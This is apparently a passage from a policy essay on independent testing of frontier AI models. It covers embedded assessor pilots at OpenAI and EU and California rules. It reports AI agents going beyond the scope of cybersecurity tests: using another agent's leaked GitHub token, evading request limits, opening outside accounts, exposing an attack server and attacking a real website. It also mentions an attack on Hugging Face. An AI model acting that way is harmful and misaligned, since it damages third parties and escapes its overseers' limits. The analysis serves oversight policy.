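A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and the developer doesn't choose its staff. But if the law doesn't require access, the company still decides when the institute gets the model. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after release, and the institute had too little time with GPT-6 Astra to finish its tests. The double-blind method that Google piloted in 2026 protects an evaluator's questions, but the company would still control when the evaluator gets access.

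### When outside tests reached real systems

Outside testing also creates a safety risk, because it can put a dangerous model in an environment that the developer doesn't run. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by outside partners. In both, the testers were using reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

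The first was at the UK institute, in a test that began on 25 July. AI agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves success. The institute gave them live internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

The institute identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another developer's models. In one of the Sol events, the model used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and opened accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The server setup didn't work, and there is no evidence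 that any real system contacted it.

The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days later.

The second incident was at Irregular, which tests AI systems for cybersecurity risks. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. It got in through what appeared to be a basic weakness, then found and used login details for the site. Irregular reported this to OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests.

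These incidents give developers good reason to insist on stricter rules about where and how outsiders test. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping a test. Such rules needn't reduce independence, because a developer can require a sealed network and prompt notice of accidents while still letting the assessor decide what to look for and what to conclude.

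Bringing testers onto the developer's own premises is a stronger measure, but it gives the developer more power over them. It also doesn't guarantee safety. In a separate incident that same summer, OpenAI's own autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for letting outsiders work inside a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. METR had already raised the dangers of internal use, and other risks depend on whether a company's monitors and procedures work. A pool member who can only chat with a launch candidate can't examine any of these.

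Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delaying publication is reasonable for a working jailbreak but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's safety tests are poor.

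In the pilot that OpenAI announced on 16 November, Apollo is examining whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

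**On-site access.** According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors can get resources such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week pilot. From early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, past test transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI supplies the devices and must approve the staff. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-level access.

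In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

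Conversations with employees matter because they know where to look, but they may not speak frankly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni sent the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October, a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before, including with outside organisations. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge in it that other versions of events are circulating.

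If Transluce objects to a restriction, it raises the objection first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI's safety work, will receive the complete findings, including anything redacted for the public. But it is one of OpenAI's own oversight bodies, and Transluce doesn't mention any appeal outside the organisation.

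Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. If these cover job moves, they could stop assessors from going straight to work for the company they have just assessed.

The field is small, and assessors sometimes go on to work for developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK institute before returning to OpenAI. Neither move was improper, and their experience probably made them better at their jobs. But an assessor who hopes to make a similar move has a reason to avoid antagonizing a potential employer.

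Organisations can have the same problem. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire is probably better seen as specialist help than as an independent check.

Apollo and Transluce negotiated clearer publication rights than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

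Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions, but can't publish results about internal-only models. It will disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

The right to describe the restrictions is probably the most valuable part. If Apollo reports that it found no covert misbehaviour, readers will want to know whether it saw all the relevant training records or a tenth of them, so they can estimate p and q themselves.

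Apollo has already used its freedom to complain. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). Apollo had also said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The pilot is a poor version of what Altman promised, because its assessor may be unable to answer its own questions. Still, the public knows about the shortfall because Apollo was allowed to disclose it.

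The table compares these terms with those for OpenAI's other outside testers.

| Term | Individual network members | Assessors who test before release | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | For project time, with no published promise about results | Offered to all, and never dependent on results | Transluce takes none, though OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Who picks the people | OpenAI | The assessor, once OpenAI has picked the organisation | The assessor, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
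| Who decides the methods | OpenAI designs the campaign, sometimes leaving testers free to explore | The assessor | The assessor, within the access OpenAI allows |
| Publishing results | No published rules for project findings | With OpenAI's written approval, under one excerpt | Apollo and Transluce can publish, subject to redactions |
| Describing the restrictions | Unknown | One excerpt makes the terms confidential | Apollo and Transluce can do so |

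### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't require them to use outside testers. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. They don't have to do this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't find anyone suitable.

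The developer appoints the evaluators, so being chosen by the developer can't by itself disqualify them. Red teaming is one of the accepted methods, but evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and suitable information security. A virologist who has never used a language model would not qualify alone, although she could contribute to a team that meets these requirements.

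Having its own pool of testers would therefore probably not be enough for a developer to satisfy the Code. A carefully chosen cohort might be, if its members were qualified and really independent. The developer would have to explain its choice of evaluators to the EU's AI Office, which could then object. The Code also forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Ordinary red-teaming campaigns are run to collect this material, so the testers would have to agree to it.

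California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risks here are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved.

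SB 53 doesn't require developers to involve outside testers. A developer could comply by accurately describing its use of hand-picked testers, or by reporting that no outsiders took part. But it can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so describing hand-picked testers' work as an independent audit could violate the law.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and developers can't use contracts to silence them. Network members whom OpenAI pays by the project are probably contractors, so a member who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report such a danger would need protection from another law.
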